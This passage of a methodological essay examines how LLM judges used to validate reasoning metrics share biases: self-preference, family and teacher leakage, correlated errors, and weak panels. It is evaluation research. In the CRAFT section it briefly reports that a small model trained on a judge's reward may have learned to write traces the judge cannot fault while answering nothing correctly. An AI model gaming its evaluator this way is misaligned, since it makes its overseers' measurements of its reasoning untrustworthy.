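A perfect measure of reasoning quality and a pure measure of style can agree equally well with a judge, so agreement alone doesn't show which one a metric is. Controlling for style separates them, but the researcher has to know which features of style affect the judge's scores and be able to measure them. Length is easy to measure, but a confident tone is harder.

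Choosing metrics by their agreement with a judge can favour the worse metric. In this model, a metric with loadings of 0.71 on both quality and style correlates 0.85 with the judge, while a perfect measure of quality correlates only 0.60. The first metric agrees more closely because it mixes quality and style as the judge does. Tuning the weights of a composite metric to match a judge pushes it towards that same mixture.

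Quality and style are probably related in real traces, since muddled thinking often produces muddled prose. A metric that measured only style would therefore still correlate somewhat with quality. That correlation would last only until developers trained models to write tidily whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed the same problem in 1959 by proposing to measure several qualities with several methods and put all the correlations in one table, which they called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The example below uses invented numbers for an automated metric and a judge that each score the same traces for logic and for clarity. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

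| | Metric: logic | Metric: clarity | Judge: logic | Judge: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric: logic | (0.85) | | | |
| Metric: clarity | 0.40 | (0.88) | | |
| Judge: logic | 0.50 | 0.46 | (0.82) | |
| Judge: clarity | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.78 | (0.84) |

The metric's scores correlate with the judge's ratings at 0.50 for logic and 0.55 for clarity. A paper that reported only these two figures could present them as evidence of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske also wanted correlations for the same quality to be clearly higher than those between different qualities. But the metric's logic score correlates at 0.44 with the judge's clarity rating, almost as high as with its logic rating. The judge's logic and clarity ratings correlate at 0.78, higher than any correlation between metric and judge.

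The metric and the judge therefore seem to agree mainly about a general impression of the trace. If they agreed specifically about logic, their logic scores might correlate at 0.50, and the metric's logic score might correlate with the judge's clarity rating at perhaps 0.20. The high correlation between the judge's own ratings could come from shared method variance, such as a halo effect, or from logical traces really being clearer. The metric's logic and clarity scores correlate at only 0.40, which makes the second explanation less likely if those scores are valid.

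Real measures sometimes fail even the test of convergent validity. Tripathi, Arora and Chakrabarti (2025), in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes*, built a matrix for the physical strain of factory work by estimating the strain on 46 people twice, once over a whole job and once over only its most demanding tasks. They used the same accurate motion sensors and questionnaire both times, but measurements of the same kind of strain correlated at only 0.149 to 0.243 because one set covered only part of the job.

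In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people rated the quality of the analogies in 90 texts by language models, and the judge, Qwen-72B, rated the same texts for analogies, fluency and how well they followed instructions. The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's analogy ratings, about twice as high as with its ratings of the other two qualities. This is good evidence that the judge's analogy ratings reflected more than fluency. The evidence would be stronger if people had rated fluency too, because we could then check whether the judge confuses fluency with good analogies more than people do.

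Most composite metrics for reasoning produce a single number, so a researcher can't build a full matrix. The researcher can still correlate that number with each of the judge's ratings and check whether the correlation is strongest for the quality the metric is meant to measure. This works only if the judge's ratings of different qualities differ from one another.

### When a judge's ratings all move together

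*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studies how much typos and other changes that preserve a question's meaning affect language models. In one experiment, GPT-5 rated Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces from 0 to 100 on logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity, justification of the answer and overall quality. All the ratings correlated with one another at 0.9 or more, so the paper uses only the overall quality rating.

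That was a sensible choice for their purpose, but it means the ratings provide almost no discriminant evidence. If a metric correlated 0.50 with GPT-5's coherence ratings, we would first guess that it correlated 0.45 with the clarity ratings (0.50 × 0.90). Reporting both figures as separate successes would in effect count the same agreement twice. We also can't tell from one judge why the ratings are so similar. GPT-5's five ratings may all reflect one overall judgment, or the traces may have been good or bad in every respect. The average rating was about 89, so a few badly broken traces could have produced much of the correlation between the ratings.

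Romanou and colleagues found that traces with correct answers received higher ratings, and took this as a sign that the ratings were meaningful. However, the judge's prompt contained the correct answer. The researchers removed the final answer from each trace and instructed GPT-5 to ignore whether the model had answered correctly, but a judge given the correct answer can often detect that a trace is leading to a different one.

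GPT-5's knowledge of the correct answers probably can't explain all of the results. Changing the wording of the questions lowered the average rating by about 2 points and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Even if GPT-5 took 40 points off every additional trace with a wrong answer, the average rating would fall by only about 1 point. GPT-5 therefore seems to have rated other traces lower as well. Those traces may have had weaker logic or just messier writing, and ratings that correlate at 0.9 do little to show which.

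### Verdicts that the rubric does not explain

A researcher may also correlate a metric with a judge's overall verdict and use the rubric to interpret that verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether judges' verdicts follow from their own ratings. On Arena-Hard, the benchmark of open-ended requests, four judge models compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict the verdict from the five ratings, first with a weighted sum and then with a formula that also included squares and products of the ratings, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts the better of the two formulas left unexplained.

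| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

If a metric agreed with DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts, we could learn very little from the rubric about what they agreed on. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts followed its own ratings much more closely, but those ratings included style and conciseness. The rank correlations between criteria were also above 0.93 for most pairs, so even with GPT-4o-mini it would be hard to say which quality a metric had matched.

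Some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following instructions. The prompt told them to consider how much each criterion matters for the request at hand, so a judge that did this would use different weights for a poem and a program, and a single formula would treat those differences as unexplained. Some may also come from the software, which recorded "no preference" when it could not extract a rating from a judge's output. This would weaken the link between ratings and verdicts. These explanations are less convincing for a judge with 90 percent of the variation unexplained. If its five ratings are nearly identical, for instance, changing their weights would hardly change the total.

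After converting the verdicts into Elo-style scores for whole models, Feuer and colleagues could explain 99.8 percent of the variation with the same five criteria. They argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. Averaging over hundreds of prompts also removes random error, and five criteria can easily fit a leaderboard with only one data point per model.

### A metric that followed people better than the judge did

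The surest way to learn the third correlation is to measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a metric, a judge and people assess the same pairs of traces to find out whether a model gives the same reasoning when it answers a question in two languages. Both traces in each pair reached the correct answer, so the study concerns similarity rather than quality, but the relation between metric, judge and people raises the same issues.

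The structural metric turns each sentence into a vector and finds the closest match for every step in the other trace. The score is high if most steps in each trace have a counterpart in the other. A simpler metric turns each whole response into one vector and compares the two. Bilingual annotators, who saw none of the scores, labelled the reasoning in each pair as the same, partially different or substantially different. The judge, GPT-5.6, used the same instructions on the English and Chinese traces.

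| Measure | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Structural metric | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.6 as judge | 0.235 |
| Whole-response similarity | 0.129 |

Sun and colleagues report a sample of 60 pairs, but their percentages and p-values for this comparison fit 45. With 45 pairs, the 95 percent intervals for correlation with human judgment are roughly 0.14 to 0.63 for the metric and −0.06 to 0.49 for the judge. These intervals overlap a great deal, so Sun and colleagues claim only that the metric is at least as faithful to human judgment as the judge is. On the full set of 60 English–Chinese pairs, the metric's correlation was 0.371.

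A low correlation with a judge can mean that the judge is the weaker measure. Suppose the metric had been validated only against GPT-5.6. If the metric's errors were unrelated to the judge's, we would expect metric and judge to correlate at about 0.10 (0.419 × 0.235). Most researchers would have abandoned the metric, although it agreed with the annotators at least as well as the judge did.

The judge, GPT-5.6, erred systematically by never using the label "substantially different". In one pair, one trace ruled out every option in turn and the other went straight to the answer. The annotators called the reasoning substantially different, but GPT-5.6 called it the same. Separating such pairs correctly would not raise a metric's agreement with this judge.

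The metric's own correlation with human labels looks modest partly because the annotators often disagreed. Sun and colleagues put the reliability of the average label at 0.61 for English and Chinese, so even a perfect measure would be expected to correlate with that label at no more than 0.78. Correcting for this raises the metric's correlation from 0.371 to 0.47. For English and Spanish, where the annotators were more consistent, it rises from 0.44 to 0.49.

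However, the instructions may have favoured the metric. They defined different reasoning in terms of missing steps, different strategies and changes in order, and the metric works by matching steps. GPT-5.6 had the same instructions, so this doesn't explain its errors, but annotators with a looser idea of "the same reasoning" might have agreed less with the metric.

### Legal exams and the judge's error

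*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) made a similar comparison for German law. Law students in Germany learn to solve a case in fixed steps: state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and conclude. Graders mark the whole written argument as well as the result. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each solution out of 100 against an expert's reference solution. Three reviewers also graded 45 of the solutions without knowing who had written them. Language models had written a third of these, and people had written the rest with or without AI help. The judge's scores correlated 0.76 with the reviewers' average grades.

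Nagl and colleagues also computed several standard text metrics. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count words and phrases that a solution shares with the reference, and semantic similarity compares the two texts as vectors. The last column of the table gives each metric's correlation with the judge's error, which is the judge's score minus the average human grade.

| Metric | With the judge (180 model solutions) | With people (45 solutions) | With the judge's error (45 solutions) |
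|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.68 | −0.44 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.72 | −0.43 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.28 | 0.32 (22 solutions) | – |

Here the metrics that agreed with the judge also agreed with the experts, and more closely than the product rule suggests. For METEOR, the rule gives 0.46 (0.61 × 0.76), but the measured value was 0.72. The two columns cover different solutions, which may explain part of the gap. The experts also graded against the reference solution, as METEOR does, which could make them agree with METEOR more than the judge's scores predict.

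METEOR, a metric from 2005, does not assess arguments, yet its scores tracked the human grades almost as well as GPT-5.4-mini's did. In these exams, people who reason correctly tend to cite the same statutes and use the same standard phrases as the reference. METEOR is therefore a useful predictor of grades under these conditions, but it does not measure legal reasoning. A model that learned to reproduce these citations and phrases could raise its METEOR score without applying the law any better.

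The judge also agreed less with people on solutions written by language models, which matter most for evaluating models. The correlation was 0.64 on these 15 solutions and 0.76 on the human-written ones. With so few solutions, the 95 percent interval for 0.64 runs from about 0.19 to 0.87, so the difference could be due to chance.

Nagl and colleagues used the judge's error to test whether GPT-5.4-mini simply rewards text that resembles the reference. If it did, they reasoned, it would score solutions with high overlap too generously, and its error would correlate positively with the text metrics. All three correlations were negative. They conclude that the judge gives high-overlap solutions less credit than people do, but warn that 45 solutions are enough to indicate only the direction of the effect.

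This test is clever because it examines only where the judge and the reviewers differ. But a negative correlation between the judge's error and overlap with the reference can also appear if the judge avoids extreme scores. Suppose reviewers give three solutions 40, 60 and 80 points and the judge gives them 50, 60 and 70. The judge's errors are +10, 0 and −10. If better solutions overlap more with the reference, the error falls as overlap rises, even though the judge does not use overlap in scoring. The average error is still zero, so the near-zero average that Nagl and colleagues report does not rule this out.

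If GPT-5.4-mini's scores spread only about 60 percent as widely as the human grades, the three correlations would be roughly −0.5 even if the judge had no preference about overlap. A judge with a mild preference for overlap could therefore still produce negative correlations. Rescaling the judge's scores to the same spread as the human grades before subtracting would remove most of this negative shift.

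## How the metric and the judge come to share errors

A metric and a judge may agree because both detect bad reasoning, or because both miss it in the same places. They are most likely to share errors when the judge's ratings depend on the same models, labels or rubric as the metric. This flaw, called circularity, can raise or lower the correlation between their scores, depending on whether the metric shares the judge's bias.

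Suppose half of a set of traces come from model X and half from model Y, and a metric and a judge correlate at 0.50 within each half. Suppose also that the judge is model X, and that it adds one standard deviation to its rating of every trace X wrote. If the metric also scores X's traces one standard deviation higher, the correlation over all the traces rises to 0.60. If the metric gives both models the same average score, the correlation falls to 0.45, and if it favours Y by one standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.20.

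### Judges that rate their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that the same model wrote. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, accounted for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them.

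On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. All eight judges favored their own answers, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. The bias persisted when the judges had no rubric, and adding the models' names made it slightly smaller. In simulated conversations with patients, it was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Even without favouritism, a language model judge can pass errors that it would make itself. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy will recommend the drug when it answers and approve of that recommendation when it judges. This affects the validation of a metric in much the same way as favouritism would.

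Self-preference also appears when a program can check the judge's verdicts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own model's failures by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 1.03, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8, and GPT-5 had about 20.

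GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. It probably caught nearly all the bugs in weaker models' code, while the bugs in its own code were ones it had already missed when writing it. Much of the ratio of 20 could therefore come from how hard the bugs were to spot. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to self-preference research in general. It proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

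Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges rate selections that models had made in a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection, and a small effect remained in the opposite direction. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it. Hiding the model's name may therefore be enough to prevent self-preference when there is little text to judge. It probably helps less with a reasoning trace, which consists entirely of text.

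### Familiar text from related models

A judge may also favour text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of responses from the same four families, and no judge evaluated its own output. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's responses won, counting a tie as half a win. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

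| Family | Wins under its own family's judge | Wins under the other three judges | Wins its judge gave to other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

The Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's responses by 7.6 points, measured against the other judges' scores for the same responses. The average over all four families was 6.7 points. Comparing one judge's scores across families instead makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge unbiased, because Qwen's responses were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0 percent and the other families 46.0 percent, while the Yi judge gave Yi 49.7 percent and the others 50.1 percent.

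Awuni and colleagues also had people compare some of the responses. Accounting for the human verdicts did not reduce the family effect. But the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items, so some differences in quality may have gone unmeasured.

Familiarity seems to explain part of the family effect. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token when the text came from a model in its own family. Once the researchers accounted for this, the effect shrank by 61 percent, although this does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

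The finding matters because some metrics measure how predictable a trace is to a language model. If that model is related to the judge, the metric and the judge will both give higher scores to the same familiar wording. This raises their correlation even if the wording is unrelated to whether the reasoning is sound.

### Judges that helped to train the model under test

Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one. If the older model or a close relative later judges the new one, it may favour habits the new model learned from that text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train a separate copy of a smaller model. The three original models then judged the trained copies against one another.

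The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If a student wins 62 percent of comparisons under its own teacher and 38 percent under its rival's teacher, its average is 50 percent. The score is 24 percent, because 62 is 24 percent above 50. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6 percent. The table shows how the score changed when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training data.

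| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writing model had learned from the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The drop to 2.8 percent may be partly due to the older judges being less consistent, since random verdicts would hide a preference. A close relation between judge and student doesn't always produce leakage either. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were −0.1 and 1.7 percent, even though each judge was the teacher of one student. Because one student's win is the other's loss, the score measures only how far the two judges disagree, not which of them is biased.

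The judges did little better than chance at recognizing their students' writing, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written a response 82 percent of the time. In a later test, the researchers had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, and leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Style therefore seems to account for much of the preference.

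Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematical ones, which is reassuring for mathematical traces. But researchers often can't tell whether a judge is related to the model under test, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

As with self-preference, if a judge favours its student, its scores correlate more strongly with metrics that also favour the student and less strongly with metrics that do not.

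### Shared labels, weights and rubrics

A metric can also inherit a judge's errors directly from its training labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote some of TRACE's training labels, and the judge was GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models tend to score confident assertions as if they were evidence, the metric and the judge will both reward such assertions, and the correlation between their scores will overstate how well the metric measures reasoning quality.

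It is hard to say how large this effect is. In what is probably the closest experiment, Li and colleagues trained students on the teacher's choices between pairs of responses instead of on its writing. The leakage score was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for students trained on the writing. A classifier trained only on labels may therefore inherit less from its teacher than a student that learns to write like it, although the experiment measured the students' writing and not their judgments.

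Tuning a metric's weights on the judge's scores causes two problems. The first is that the weights can fit chance patterns in those scores. If we fit weights to *k* features on *n* traces, and the features have no real relation to the judge's scores, the expected squared correlation is still *k* / (*n* − 1). With 10 features and 100 traces, this is about 0.10, so the metric would correlate with the judge at roughly 0.3 by chance. Testing the finished metric on new traces removes this problem.

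However, new traces do not remove a bias that tuning has copied from the judge, so the metric will keep agreeing with that judge on every new set. Surface features such as length can predict many labels. Chen and colleagues found that a model reading only the surface form of responses could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets. The human votes in MT-Bench were among the easiest to reproduce, at 67.4 percent, so tuning on human labels carries some of the same risk.

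If the metric and the judge share a rubric, both will penalize whatever the rubric wrongly treats as a fault and ignore whatever it leaves out. For instance, a metric that counts repetitions and a judge using the rubric for the Filtered Reasoning Score would both penalize repetition, even when it was a useful check.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) suggests how a shared text might affect judges. The study tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, alongside GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation, so it works rather like an automated metric. All five judges read the same criteria, while the human raters had worked from each benchmark's original instructions.

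On essays by English learners, 36.3 percent of the human labels were in the top two of five levels. Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2 percent of their labels there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the shared criteria omitted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Decider received the same criteria and, in one of its settings, matched the human labels about as often as individual raters did.

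### Different companies, same mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company avoids some of these connections, but models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

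On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 points higher when two models came from the same company, but about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this agreement is probably harmless. Certain wrong options tempt everyone, and if the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on right answers that are marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

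In an invented example, the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When it and another model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers that the judge also gave | 54 | 77 |
| Wrong answers that the judge also gave | 8 | 4 |
| Answers the judge marks as correct | 62 | 81 |

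The weaker model gains more from sharing the judge's errors than it loses on questions that it got right and the judge got wrong. If it and the judge gave the same wrong answer on only a third of the questions they both got wrong, it would score 59 and gain nothing. The stronger model loses 9 points because the judge can't recognize correct answers that it did not find itself. A metric will therefore fit the judge's marks better if it shares the judge's errors than if it recognizes the stronger model's extra correct answers. Giving the judge the correct answers solves this problem for final answers, but not for the steps that lead to them.

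The decision models provide a more direct test, because their design differs so much from that of the other judges. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of ratings, covering essays, dialogues and assistants' replies. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

The expected figure for independent errors was 50.3 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch based it on how often each language model gave the same answer to other items with the same criterion and human label, so it already accounts for a judge that is generally strict. The language models' verdicts repeated the Decider's confident errors 86.5 percent of the time, against an expected 47.9 percent. With higher-priced models from the same companies, the figure for Jev was little changed at 94.8 percent.

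Training data may explain some of the shared errors. The released code for training the Decider uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closely related to one of the judges, but the number of labels is unknown. Jev's training data are secret.

These shared errors would mislead anyone who validated Jev against language models alone. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, the average weighted kappa among Jev and the three language models was 0.66, while their average kappa with the human labels was 0.31. On all seven sets, the automated judges agreed more with one another than with people.

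The human labels are open to doubt, though. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on items that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable opinions that most raters did not share.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that one model's judgment of another's output is circular by construction, so neither a better judge nor calibration can solve the problem. That seems too strong. Researchers can measure how far two models share errors, and it varies a lot. Some judges have also done well when tested against human experts, as GPT-5 did on olympiad proofs. The objection is much more convincing when researchers have tested a judge only against other models.

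### SMART and a second pair of judges

Some researchers have checked their own work for circularity. *SMART* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematics benchmark with a task in which models extract the key information from a problem. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers and was also one of the models under test. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 then rated, from 1 to 100, how closely each model's answer matched the reference, and the final score was the average of the two ratings.

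To find out whether this favoured GPT-4.1, Hou and colleagues scored seven models again with DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that no score changed by more than 0.08 points and conclude that there was no statistically significant circularity bias, but they give no significance test. The published averages for Qwen2.5-72B differ by 0.12 points, which is more than the reported maximum but still tiny.

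DeepSeek-V3 was in both pairs of judges, so the averaged scores show only half of any difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude. We can recover GPT-4.1's individual ratings from the published figures. GPT-4.1 gave its own answers 95.41 and Claude gave them 95.25, a difference of 0.16 points. Averaged over the other six models, the two judges differed by about 0.02 points. If GPT-4.1 favoured its own answers, it did so by a small fraction of a point. Claude rated its own answers lower than the other two judges did.

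The check is therefore good evidence against a large self-preference in this task, but weaker evidence for the ranking, because the seven models' scores are within 1.2 points of one another. With the new judges, GPT-5 moved from fourth to second and GPT-4.1 from second to third.

The check also left GPT-4.1's reference answers in place. A model that organizes information the way GPT-4.1 does would match them more closely, whichever judge made the comparison. People reviewed a random 10 percent of the references, which protects against factual mistakes but not against this advantage. Having a different model or people write new references would test for it.

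Changing judges can reveal only errors that the judges don't share. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts, and each is wrong about 10 of 100 traces. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82 traces. If they are wrong about the same 10, they will agree on all 100. The perfect agreement would look like better evidence, although the judges are equally accurate in both cases.

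Some measurements of self-preference have the same weakness. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge with three "gold" judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so it would miss a bias that all of them share. Human grades, such as those Nagl and colleagues had for German law exams, could reveal it.

### CRAFT and the same judge in training and testing

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer questions from a set of documents and cite their evidence. Their method, CRAFT, used Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge to reward traces that were consistent and supported by the documents. After training, the same judge measured the share of traces that were "faithful" in this sense. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, that share rose from 58.5 to 83.9 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

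To test whether the model had simply learned what this judge scores highly, Liu and colleagues trained another version without the judge's reward, using only rewards that a program can compute, for format, citations and correct answers. That version reached 82.0 percent. Across all 12 combinations of dataset and trace format, the judge's reward added only 1.5 to 2.3 points to faithfulness. It also added 1.6 to 2.0 points to the share of correct answers, which does not depend on the judge. For this model, training on the judge's reward explains little of the improvement. The comparison cannot detect biases the judge already had, such as scoring text from other Qwen models higher.

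As a separate check, two human annotators assessed 500 of the trained model's traces on MuSiQue. The judge agreed with them on 93 percent of individual decisions, with an average kappa of 0.78. Liu and colleagues fairly describe this as "reducing but not eliminating" the concern about circularity. The judge was slightly more lenient, passing about 81.5 percent of the checks compared with the annotators' 80.3 percent, but an error of about one point could not account for an increase of 25 points.

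The annotators used the judge's four criteria, so they could not discover whether those criteria miss something important. They also saw only traces from the trained model, so they could not check whether the judge was too strict with the untrained model's traces. If it was, the improvement would look larger than it really was.

After training, the smallest CRAFT model, with half a billion parameters, answered none of the questions correctly in two of the trace formats, yet the judge rated 84 to 92 percent of its traces as faithful, up from between 2 and 14 percent before training. A trace can be faithful to its documents and still reach a wrong answer, but it is hard to believe that a model could reason well from the evidence almost every time and never be right. The model may have learned to write traces that claimed too little for the judge to fault. The annotators assessed none of this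 model's traces, and the version trained without the judge's reward had 7 billion parameters, so neither check covers the case where the judge's ratings look least believable.

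## Validation designs that do not depend on one judge

### Nine judges and two effective votes

A researcher who distrusts one judge can use several and take a majority vote or an average rating. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges give yes-or-no verdicts, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all err on the same traces, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, which is no better than a single judge.

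To find out where real panels fall between these extremes, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ with one another,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Averaging the scores of *k* independent judges divides the variance of their error by *k*. Correlated errors cancel out less, so the formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance. That number is *k* when the error correlation φ is 0, and 1 when φ is 1.

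Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or 2.56.

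The table gives the results for MNLI and three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains an observation, and RewardBench asks which of two responses is better. The last column shows results from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but errs independently of the others.

| Items | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
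|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a demanding test, because nobody can identify that judge without human labels. The nine judges average 67.5 percent accuracy on MNLI, based on Kohli's published error rates, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. A panel therefore gives reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge.

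Making a panel more independent is hard. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.93, since the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the number of effective votes, to 1.94. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy simulated for judges with independent errors.

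Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they look. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli would have expected about 0.02 percent to be wrong if the judges' errors were independent.

Ambiguity explains only part of the correlation between the judges' errors. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people chose the same label. A bigger uncertainty is whether the figures apply to reasoning traces, because three of the four tasks consist of short inference items, and judges have more chances to notice different things in a long trace. Researchers can calculate φ for their own panel, but they need human labels to know which verdicts are errors.

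### What people can detect and a panel cannot

A panel dilutes a preference that only one judge has, but a preference that all the judges share survives the averaging in full.

Contreras (2026) used both model and human judges in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The study gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and compared their answers with ratings of what they wrote. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 responses, and no judge rated models from its own developer. Contreras still made human ratings the primary criterion and had 151 people rate 300 of the responses.

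On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to a user and engages with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The judges' ratings correlated 0.59 with people's. A researcher who used only the judges would probably have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Noise in the human ratings explains little of the gap, since correcting for unreliability raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. The correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting.

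The evidence for a shared bias is still weak. It comes from 25 models and one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 and no correction for multiple tests, and Contreras calls it suggestive. The study also concerns personality-like traits, which are more subjective than the validity of a proof.

### Correcting the judge with a human-rated sample

Human ratings cost too much for every trace, but a small set can reveal how a judge errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use such a set to estimate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of sound traces that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unsound traces that it rejects. The corrected estimate is

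share of sound traces = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

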